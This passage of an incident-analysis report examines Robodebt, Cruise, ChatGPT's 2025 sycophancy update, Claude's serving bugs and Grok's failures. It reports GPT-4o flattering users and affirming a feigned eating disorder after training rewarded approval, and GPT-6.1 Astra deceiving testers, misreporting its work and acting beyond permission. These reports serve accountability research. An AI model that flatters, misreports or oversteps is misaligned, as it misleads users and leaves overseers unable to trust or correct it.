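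This gap also makes it hard to say why the crash happened here and not elsewhere. The map error helps explain it, because the same software would probably have kept the car stopped on a correctly mapped stretch of road. Waymo, the obvious comparison, ran robotaxis in the same city under the same regulators, but there is no record of one of its cars in the same situation. Without Cruise's design reviews, it is also impossible to tell whether a more careful company would have chosen another rule.

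The power to compel evidence could have filled some gaps. Quinn Emanuel learned only after Cruise's mass layoffs that two remote operators had apparently seen or heard important parts of the crash. One declined an interview and the other didn't respond. The firm also interviewed no regulators, so its account of the disputed meetings relies mainly on Cruise's staff and records. But it had unlimited access to the company's employees and documents, and could presumably have asked who approved the pullover rule and what risks they had considered. Its instructions, however, were to examine Cruise's dealings with officials.

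A multi-level method would have helped more here than in the Uber case, where federal investigators had already examined how the company was managed before the crash. Empty boxes for the approval of the pullover rule would have shown that the two inquiries had missed something, but investigators could have filled them only if Cruise let them. The DMV was in a stronger position because it could make answers a condition of returning the permit. It asked Cruise for a root cause analysis and for changes to its safety procedures and its analysis of hazards to pedestrians. Those requests come closer to the missing part of the explanation than anything Cruise asked its lawyers to investigate.

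## Australia's Robodebt scheme, 2015–2019

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that compared welfare records with tax records and billed people for benefits that officials assumed they had received by mistake. It raised debts against about 433,000 people, many of whom owed nothing. Some sources deny that the software was AI, because it did little more than match records and do division. The AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 57, *Australian Automated Debt Assessment System Issued False Notices to Thousands*, but a note in the entry describes the software as probably "a rules-based system without machine learning components". The technical fault is simple, and almost everything else that needs explaining concerns what government officials did.

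### How averaging created false debts

Under Australian law, a benefit depends on what the recipient earned in each fortnight, but employers only had to report a person's annual pay to the tax office. The scheme's software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer gave, which was often the whole tax year.

In a hypothetical case, a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and nothing from January to June. She claims benefits for those last six months and correctly reports no income, so she owes nothing. Australia's tax year runs from July to June, so the software spreads her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights and treats her as earning A$1,000 in each. Under benefit rules simplified for this example, the full payment is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would entitle her to only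 A$50. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed benefits, or A$5,850 in total, and the scheme adds a 10 percent penalty.

If her employer had reported the actual dates she worked, the software would have put all her income in the first half of the year and found no debt. Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but *Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2023) reports that only 2 to 6 percent of people on the two main benefits had steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, an expert for the later inquiry, points out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that students were especially exposed because the academic year doesn't match the tax year.

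A model-centric postmortem could cover all this in a page, along with some ordinary bugs, such as deleting income that people had already declared. Its main remedy would be never to raise a debt from averaged income alone, which is what the government decided in November 2019. It would explain why the debts were wrong, but not why the department that ran the scheme sent them out despite having most of this diagnosis before the scheme began. In 2014 the department's own analysis found that just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

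### What changed in 2015

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) answered much of that question in its July 2023 report, which made 57 recommendations. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the report's overview, which compares the scheme with earlier practice.

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had matched its records with tax data for years. It reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. An officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, make the employer supply exact pay details. Officers seldom used income averaging, and usually only when the recipient agreed that the average reflected their real income.

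Under Robodebt, the department planned 866,857 reviews covering three past tax years, with as little staff involvement as possible. It now treated the tax figure as correct unless the recipient could disprove it, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that recipients would have to respond online.

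The software used averaging when people did not respond, and in the 2015 pilots about 60 percent did not, far more than the budget planning had assumed. Staff drafted a brief on the pilots for the head of the department, but it did not go forward. In early 2016 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, warned her managers that the process missed information needed to calculate debts properly. The department fully launched the online system that September anyway. By 27 January 2017, 76 percent of the people the system had processed, or 99,404 people, had averaged debts.

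### How the scheme got past the checks

Compliance staff at Human Services had proposed income averaging in June 2014, after misreading a provision of social security law. Later that year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, warned that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 the new social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a brief that mentioned the need for legislation. Less than two weeks later, officials had a draft cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and said no legislation was necessary. A cabinet committee approved the measure on 25 March. It was the main part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

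By January 2017 the media were widely reporting cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, had begun an inquiry. Social Services obtained new in-house advice that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no law for it, and gave this to the Ombudsman without the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, officials provided it but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the plan to address the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman reported in April that the system's rules complied with the law, and ministers cited that report against critics from then on.

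Other oversight bodies also failed to stop the scheme. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services corrected those cases but kept using averaging, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish such rulings. According to Clarke and colleagues, the privacy regulator learned in January 2016 that the department might be using tax file numbers unlawfully but did not open an investigation. In 2018 an outside law firm's draft advice said averaging was not permissible, but nobody had it finalized. Human Services asked the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, for advice only when two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. The Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence.

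### Refunds, compensation and findings of misconduct

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. In November 2020, it settled a first class action for another A$112 million, including legal costs. The Royal Commission's report discusses three suicides associated with the scheme.

In June 2026 a court approved a further settlement, the largest in an Australian class action, which brought the government's total costs above A$2.4 billion (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). About 125,000 people will receive tax-free compensation (AAP, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*) under a law that parliament passed in September (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The company that funded the lawsuit has appealed over its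 own share (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC's investigation report, *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026), found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services about averaging in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison. It referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions that had helped to explain what happened were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak.

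### The AcciMap

This table places the main factors on the six system levels, with department executives in place of company management. The last column lists the arrows.

| System level | Contributory factors | What they led to |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Ministers want large savings from welfare; a cabinet committee approves the plan without learning of averaging or the legal advice | Officials rush the plan; the scheme starts without the legislation it needs |
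| Regulators and standards bodies | The Ombudsman accepts a false explanation; the tribunal leaves its rulings unpublished | The scheme survives the criticism of 2017 |
| Department executives | Nobody seeks independent legal advice; officials leave the 2014 advice out of the cabinet proposal and mislead the Ombudsman | The cabinet committee approves the plan; the Ombudsman clears it |
| Technical and operational management | Staff stop checking pay with employers; the department launches the system without properly evaluating the pilots | Recipients have to disprove debts themselves |
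| People and processes at the time | Many recipients never see the letter, can't find old payslips, or confirm a yearly total without knowing how the department will use it | The software uses averaging |
| Model, equipment and surroundings | The software spreads yearly income evenly | False debts, penalties and referrals to debt collectors |

Two of the most important arrows point up from the departments, one to the cabinet committee and one to the Ombudsman. Rasmussen warned that control is only as good as the information that reaches the controllers. He was mainly concerned with lost or delayed reports, but in Robodebt officials sent false ones.

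### The three tests

The missing legal advice passes the counterfactual test most clearly. The Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that if officials had obtained competent independent advice before the cabinet committee met, the scheme would very likely not have gone ahead without new legislation, if at all. That legislation would have had to change people's entitlements retrospectively, and the Royal Commission thought it would certainly have met opposition in parliament.

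The two inquiries disagree about Morrison. The Royal Commission said he allowed cabinet to be misled, because he had signed a brief that mentioned legislation and then didn't ask why the proposal said none was needed. The Anti-Corruption Commission reasoned that if he had asked, his officials would probably have replied that they now better understood how the scheme complied with the law, and he could reasonably have accepted that. The proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio, and the committee met for hours at a time for weeks. On this reasoning, his failure to ask doesn't belong on the map, because asking would not have stopped the scheme.

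The pressure for savings belongs there, though it can't all have come from him. Compliance staff were already under pressure to review more cases when they proposed averaging, six months before he became minister. His demand for savings better explains why the plan moved so fast than how it began. The Anti-Corruption Commission accepted his evidence that he never told officials to avoid legislation.

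The scheme was already running when the Ombudsman reported in April 2017, but the report probably prolonged it. The online system had sent about 169,000 debt notices by that January, and Clarke and colleagues put the eventual number of debts at 794,000. An adverse finding on legality in the report could have prevented a large share of the later debts.

Robodebt is an unusually good comparison for the second test because, before 2015, the same department had used the same tax data, and occasionally the same averaging, without sending false debts on anything like this scale. A *Guardian* story in the database entry does say that some unlawful debts were older than the scheme. The evidence that staff required had changed, and neither the arithmetic nor automation alone can explain the difference. The department started with a manual version of the scheme in July 2015, which already used averaging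 far more than before, and unlawful debts continued after it put a manual step back before the calculation in 2017. Human involvement helped when an officer had to find out what somebody had actually earned, but did little when the officer only had to approve an average.

The third test also gives a clear result. The Royal Commission recommended that officials attach any advice on the need for legislation to budget proposals, that departments have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that the tribunal's successor publish its significant social security rulings. None of these measures would follow from an account of the software, and each addresses a specific point where somebody could have stopped the scheme. By February 2026 the government had carried out the first two. Some of the Commission's other recommendations add less. An engineer could have suggested its recommendation to publish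 the rules that the software follows, and it's hard to tell when an agency has followed its recommendation to design policies "with a primary emphasis on the recipients".

### What the Royal Commission's powers added

Evidence for the lower half of the map was available long before the Royal Commission. A Senate committee reported in June 2017 that the department had shifted its own checking onto recipients and reversed the burden of proof. It recommended that staff calculate debts from actual fortnightly earnings, but the government refused. Clarke and colleagues relied on published sources because the department resisted requests for its records. They had to cite evidence from the Royal Commission for the early legal advice and the misleading cabinet proposal.

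The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had much more evidence to work with. It issued 200 notices to give information and 180 to produce documents, received over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. It could compare successive drafts of the proposal and ask the officials who had handled them why averaging had disappeared from the text. An outsider using a systematic method would have known to look at how cabinet had approved the scheme, but would not have known what was in the drafts.

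The Ombudsman's inquiry is the more telling comparison because it considered whether the scheme was legal and asked for the earlier advice, as an analyst with an AcciMap should have done. The Ombudsman received false answers and accepted them even though they were unconvincing. The Royal Commission had the advantages of sworn testimony and a new government willing to investigate its predecessor.

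### Whether a deliberate policy is an accident

Much of Robodebt was not an accident, because the government wanted it. Officials chose to make recipients disprove their debts and continued to use averaging after lawyers had objected. Analysing these choices as failures of a safety system may misrepresent a policy as a malfunction. The title of a teaching case, *Managing unintended consequences of algorithmic decision-making* (2023), has that problem. By contrast, the Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia's Robodebt scheme* blames a political culture that scapegoated welfare recipients. The AI Incident Database labels the intent behind the incident "Unintentional" in the English version of its entry but "Intentional" in a Spanish version.

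The argument for using accident methods here is that the government intended to recover overpayments cheaply and did not want false debts. This is partly right for the period up to the end of 2016. The published findings suggest that officials were reckless about false debts rather than eager to create them. When Judge Bernard Murphy approved the first class-action settlement in 2021, he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he preferred a "stuff-up" to a conspiracy as an explanation. Later inquiries had better evidence and did find deliberate deception, but its purpose was to hide the legal problem, not to bill people who owed nothing.

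The reply is much weaker for the period after January 2017, because by then journalists and welfare organizations had told ministers that averaging was producing wrong debts. Continuing the scheme meant accepting those debts. An analyst should therefore ask separately how an unlawful plan got approved and why people who knew about the harm let it go on.

An AcciMap can include deliberate acts, because the counterfactual test doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. But it shows an official who misled the Ombudsman in the same way as a recipient who missed a letter. The map therefore omits a moral difference that matters to the victims, in addition to the usual risk of spreading the blame too thinly. Readers also need separate findings about conduct, such as those of the Anti-Corruption Commission. Rasmussen's account of drift also fits Robodebt badly, because it describes people who can't see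 how their decisions combine, whereas some officials knew of the legal objection and kept it from cabinet.

The objection is strongest if we suppose that the departments had been honest and parliament had passed the necessary law. Most of the factors in the upper half of the map would then disappear, but the woman in the example would still have received a bill for A$5,850 plus the penalty. The bill would have been lawful because parliament had decided that she should pay it.

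## Two developer postmortems: ChatGPT's flattery and Claude's infrastructure bugs, 2025

In 2025 two AI companies published unusually detailed explanations of faults in their own chatbots. OpenAI explained why an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and Anthropic explained why Claude had given worse answers for several weeks. Both companies could consult their own records without needing legal powers, and both chose what to publish. OpenAI's account traces the fault beyond the model to a management decision, but no further. Anthropic's is mostly technical, and there may be little more to find.

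### Five days of flattery

ChatGPT then ran on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI had launched in May 2024 and updated several times since. OpenAI began releasing another update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It praised users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about going hungry and ChatGPT supplied them.

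OpenAI staff watched users' reactions for two days and concluded by Sunday that the update had gone wrong. Late that night they removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives in every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of OpenAI's two posts on the incident.

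### How a reward for pleasing users can backfire

OpenAI trains an update in two stages. The model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. It then writes its own answers, which OpenAI scores with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the model's behaviour depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how it weights them.

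The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is often a useful sign of a mistake, but people also like to hear that they are right. In an invented example, a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90 percent of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. At 60 percent, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. A new signal can therefore change which answer the model learns to give, even though the main signal still scores the honest answer higher.

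OpenAI's update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally.

This diagnosis is only partly confirmed. Restoring the old version showed that the update as a whole caused the flattery, but not how much each change contributed. To measure that, OpenAI would have had to train versions that each left out one change and compare them, and its posts contain no such results.

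### What OpenAI knew before the launch

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. But this was weak evidence that the update was good for them. The test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it measured much the same thing that the new training signal had rewarded, and a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both.

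The only warning came from experienced staff who talk to each model before launch, an exercise that OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them said the new version felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI's published principles for its models discourage sycophancy, but no test in the launch process measured it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but this work was not yet part of the launch process.

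OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and a few testers' impressions. It launched the update because trial users had liked it, and later described this as "the wrong call".

Outsiders can't easily judge how bad that decision was at the time, because OpenAI has not published how often testers had doubts about earlier updates or how often those doubts were right. The lack of a sycophancy test is easier to criticize, because the company already knew about the risk and had told its model not to be sycophantic.

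### The company's account, sorted by level

OpenAI published its first post on 29 April and its second three days later. The first was a model-centric postmortem, in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in training and promised better training, more guardrails and broader testing. OpenAI did not mention the testers' doubts or the decision to launch anyway until the second post. Willison (2025), a software developer, had called the first post "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

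| System level | What OpenAI reported | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Nothing | Whether any law applied to a chatbot's personality |
| Regulators and standards bodies | Nothing | Whether anyone outside the company saw the test results |
| Company management | The review process did not formally treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch | Who set that policy, and for what reasons |
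| Technical and operational management | The launch process had no test for sycophancy; OpenAI launched the update despite testers' doubts | Who made the decision, and whether there was a deadline |
| People and processes at the time | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off; trial users liked it | What the testers wrote, and who read it |
| Model, equipment and surroundings | A new reward signal helped to weaken the main one; memory may have made flattery worse | How much each change contributed |

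The launch decision passes the counterfactual test as clearly as any factor in the report's six cases, because without it no ordinary user would have encountered the new version. The lack of a test for flattery also passes if such a test would have detected the flattery and OpenAI would have let a bad result stop the launch. The second condition is doubtful, because OpenAI already had evaluations for deception but had used them more to track progress than to block launches.

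The decision is hard to place on the map because OpenAI writes only that "we" decided. If a product team approved the update as routine, it belongs to operational management, and the remedy might be to involve someone more senior. If executives heard the testers' objections and overruled them, the decision belongs one level higher and needs a different remedy.

OpenAI's staff probably didn't need the three days between the posts to discover that colleagues had raised doubts, so the extra explanation in the second post came mostly from the company's willingness to examine, or disclose, its own decisions. This required neither an AcciMap nor anyone to compel the evidence. By contrast, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), a framework for finding the causes of agents' failures, uses the update as an example of a "system factor". None of the four kinds it lists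 (training data, learning methods, system prompts and the code around the model) would include the launch decision.

### Whether commercial pressure played a part

Pressure to release products quickly is one possible cause behind the launch decision. Eight days before the update, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI for giving deception and manipulation a lower priority in its safety framework. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called this a mistake and wondered whether the company was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Another researcher, who was unaffiliated with OpenAI and spoke anonymously, thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the terms of service, and said the risk was hard to test before launch.

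Etzioni voiced a suspicion about a different decision, and he did so before the flattery began. The change to the framework probably fails the counterfactual test too. OpenAI used the framework to check potentially frontier models for severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It expected the April update to be "fairly subtle", so a stricter rule on persuasion in the framework would probably not have applied to it.

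Commercial pressure could still have contributed in a more ordinary way, through a release date or a user growth target. Anyone who alleges this would need evidence specific to this launch, since OpenAI presumably also wanted to grow before its earlier updates. Those updates are also the best comparison for the second test, why the incident happened here and not elsewhere. OpenAI describes no earlier rollback of this kind, so the new training changes explain why this update went wrong better than company-wide pressure does, and the review process explains why OpenAI didn't stop it.

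Outsiders have mostly examined the effects on users. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* examined ChatGPT's sycophancy after a *New York Times* article by Kashmir Hill about chatbot conversations that had sent people "spiraling". Such cases make the incident more serious, but they don't explain why OpenAI approved the update.

### From flattery to GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI promised several organizational changes in May 2025. It would add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, give more weight to testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try an update first. It would also announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. Most importantly, it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. A multi-level analyst would add little beyond asking who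 would have the authority to block a launch and whether anyone outside the company could check that OpenAI kept its promises.

In September 2026, OpenAI did hold back a model because of its behaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra was due for release in October, in ChatGPT and the company's coding tool, Codex. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) summarizes the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting on Astra's alignment tests, which assess whether a model follows people's intentions. Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to reach outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as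 saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray writes that OpenAI would not release Astra, while Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) describes the decision as a delay.

In 2025 a bad result on deception would not normally have blocked a launch, so this looks like the promised change being put into practice. But it doesn't show that OpenAI would now decide a case like the GPT-4o update differently. That update had good test results, though a few testers were uneasy, while Astra did badly in the tests. Astra was also a major new model, and the decision came during a wider industry push to slow down, one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The decision may therefore have had little to do with the lessons of the flattery incident.

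The upper levels of the map have changed as well. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described alignment testing and close monitoring even for models that only its own staff use. Rules like California's probably would not have stopped the GPT-4o update if they had been in force in April 2025. The framework draws on OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks from advanced AI, and a small change in how a chatbot responds to users would probably not have qualified. The map therefore should not include the absence of such rules as a cause.

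### Three bugs in Claude's infrastructure

Anthropic's incident is a useful control case because it had no obvious equivalent of the launch decision. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models. Anthropic serves Claude on Nvidia's graphics processors, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs.

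| Bug | Models and dates | Effect | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sonnet 4, from 5 August | Requests went to servers set up for a different context window | Corrected routing from 4 September |
| Output corruption | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; syntax errors in code | Reversed the faulty server configuration |
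| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks; probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | Claude sometimes ignored the most probable next word | Reversed the change, then used an exact calculation |

The routing error sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for an upcoming version of the model that could read up to a million tokens, or pieces of words, at once. At first it affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread load between servers, and the share rose, reaching 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August.

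Far more people than that had at least one bad request. About 30 percent of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had a message go to the wrong server. If each request were independent, somebody who sent 45 requests would have had about a 30 percent chance of this even at the original rate of 0.8 percent. But the routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Fewer people were affected as a result, but the problem was worse for them, which may help explain why some users complained bitterly while others noticed nothing.

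The compiler bug was harder to find. Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token, then picks at random from the most likely ones, usually those that together make up 99 or 99.9 percent of the probability. The model calculated these probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, which translates the program for Google's chips, moved some of the steps to a more precise 32-bit format. Different steps could then give different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped. For example, if "Paris" had a 95 percent chance of being the next token and was dropped, Claude had to choose from the tokens that made up the other 5 percent.

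Anthropic had added a workaround for a related fault in December 2024. In August 2025 engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes gave completely wrong results. This resembles Rasmussen's point about backup safeguards, which can conceal a weakness until somebody removes them. The symptoms depended on unrelated operations and even on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

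Anthropic's tests had missed the three bugs, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Because the bugs overlapped and had different symptoms, the complaints didn't point to a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic responded with more sensitive tests, continuous quality checks on the systems that serve the public, and better tools for investigating users' reports.

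### Looking for a cause higher up

Several factors above the equipment level pass the counterfactual test, at least for how long the incident lasted. With better tests or a routine for comparing complaints with recent changes, Anthropic would probably have found the routing error sooner. Looser privacy rules might also have helped, though they would obviously have reduced users' privacy. Anthropic identified all of these factors itself, so an AcciMap would mostly rearrange them without adding explanatory power.

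The use of three hardware platforms is a better candidate. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who wondered whether the flexibility was worth slower development and the harm to customers. Two of the bugs were specific to TPUs, although the routing error could have happened on any hardware. Still, giving up a whole class of chips would be an excessive response to two bugs that engineers could fix. Mike Hearn, a commenter on Hacker News, criticized the apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code. Adding them would be a smaller change, but it is a technical remedy, and such a test might have missed a bug that appeared or disappeared depending on the surrounding operations.

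An outside investigator would most want to ask about capacity. Anthropic's head of reliability, Todd Underwood, said the company had capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. If true, that rules out a deliberate reduction in quality to save capacity, but it doesn't explain why engineers changed the load balancing on 29 August. If they did it to relieve overloaded servers, a shortage of capacity helped the problem grow from 0.8 percent to 16 percent. The arrow should be dotted because the reason for the change isn't public.

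The technical account does very well on the second test. Customers could also use Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. At its peak, the routing error affected 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004 percent on Google's, and the other two bugs affected neither service. The models and Anthropic's management were the same across services, so they can't explain the difference, but differences in the serving systems can. I know of few management factors that could pass such a direct comparison.

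A later incident weakens the case for stopping there. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again traced a month of complaints to three separate causes. On 4 March the company had lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning to make it faster. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made Claude repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made Claude worse at coding. The company's tests again failed to reproduce the problem at first, six months after it had promised to make them more sensitive.

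The first of these causes was a deliberate choice. Tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits at the new setting, and Anthropic judged the tradeoff worthwhile. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. Investigators looking only for faulty code would have missed this cause, because the software worked as intended. Anthropic also found that many of its staff were not using the public version of Claude Code, and that two unrelated internal changes had made the second problem hard to reproduce. It promised to have more staff use the public version, test every system prompt change more widely and release risky changes gradually.

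These are organizational causes, and again the company reported them itself. They may have recurred because Anthropic carried out its 2025 promises fully but the promises were inadequate, or because the promises never covered changes to Claude Code. Neither postmortem shows which. The second explanation is plausible, since the 2026 faults were in the product and did not affect the programming interface that outside developers use. An analyst with access to the company's records could find out by checking who was responsible for each 2025 promise and which products it covered.

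### How the databases' rules apply

Neither 2025 event fits easily into the public incident databases. Under the OECD's definition, the flattery would be an incident if it harmed somebody's health, even indirectly, and otherwise a hazard. The exchange about hunger wouldn't settle this, because the user was pretending. Claude's bugs are probably too minor for the AI Incident Database, but Anthropic has a different kind of public log, its status page. There, *Model output quality* (2025) records the bugs as a service incident, with dates and the models affected. Its first full update listed only two bugs, and the explanation was in a separate postmortem. For the flattery, Ezell and colleagues relied on OpenAI's posts, and they argue that incident databases don't systematically record the information needed to identify causes.

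### When a technical account is enough

A technical account is enough when reversing a change removes the fault, technical differences explain who was affected, and nobody who could have prevented the harm set aside a warning. Claude's 2025 bugs nearly meet these conditions. The remaining doubt about server capacity would justify asking the engineers who changed the load balancing, but not spending weeks interviewing executives and regulators. The harm was also mostly temporary, and Anthropic had already found the organizational weaknesses that slowed detection.

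The GPT-4o update meets the first condition but not the last, because testers had doubts and OpenAI launched it anyway. Correcting the reward signals would prevent the same kind of flattery, but it wouldn't help the next time testers have doubts about a model with good test results. Repeated failures are another reason to look further. Engineers can reasonably be left to improve the tests after one undetected drop in quality, but after a second, somebody should also check what happened to the first list of improvements.

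## Repeated failures of the Grok chatbot, 2025–2026

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, which Elon Musk founded. People can use it on its website and app, or tag its account in a post on Musk's social network, X, to get a public reply. Between May 2025 and January 2026, Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, posted antisemitic messages and made sexualized images of real people. xAI gave a different explanation each time. If a higher-level cause contributed to all three failures, Grok would probably have failed again even after xAI repaired each technical fault, and xAI could have dealt with that cause before the images appeared.

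### "White genocide" in unrelated answers, May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok started answering unrelated questions with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), people who asked about a picture of a dog or a baseball player's performance got replies about the killing of white farmers. When they objected, Grok apologized but then returned to the same subject. The next day it cast doubt on the number of Jews who died in the Holocaust.

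xAI blamed a change to Grok's system prompt. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide conspiracy* quotes its statement that an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had got around xAI's review process for prompts, as the company admitted in a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

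xAI restored the old prompt. It also promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not say what had happened to the staff responsible, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out, or whether the same change had caused the answers about the Holocaust.

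Ezell and colleagues use the incident as an example of a faulty system prompt. The prompt explains the strange answers well, but not how somebody could change it in the middle of the night. xAI had already had a warning in February 2025, when it blamed a former OpenAI employee for a prompt change that kept Grok from naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation. Three months later, its review process still didn't stop a similar change.

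### Antisemitic posts, July 2025

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) connects this with an update the weekend before, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the instruction on 8 July. Patrick Hall, who teaches machine learning at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. They learn from unfiltered online text, and he thought the changes had encouraged Grok to reproduce its toxic parts.

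In an apology on 12 July, xAI also blamed an update to code outside the language model. For 16 hours, the update had made Grok prone to repeating extremist views from the posts it was answering. The company removed that code.

xAI did not describe the July changes as unauthorized. If they had gone through the normal process, the main remedy from May, a review that employees can't bypass, would have worked as intended and still let them through. The monitoring team might have limited the damage, but xAI has not said whether the team existed by then or when it noticed the posts.

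### Sexualized images, December 2025 and January 2026

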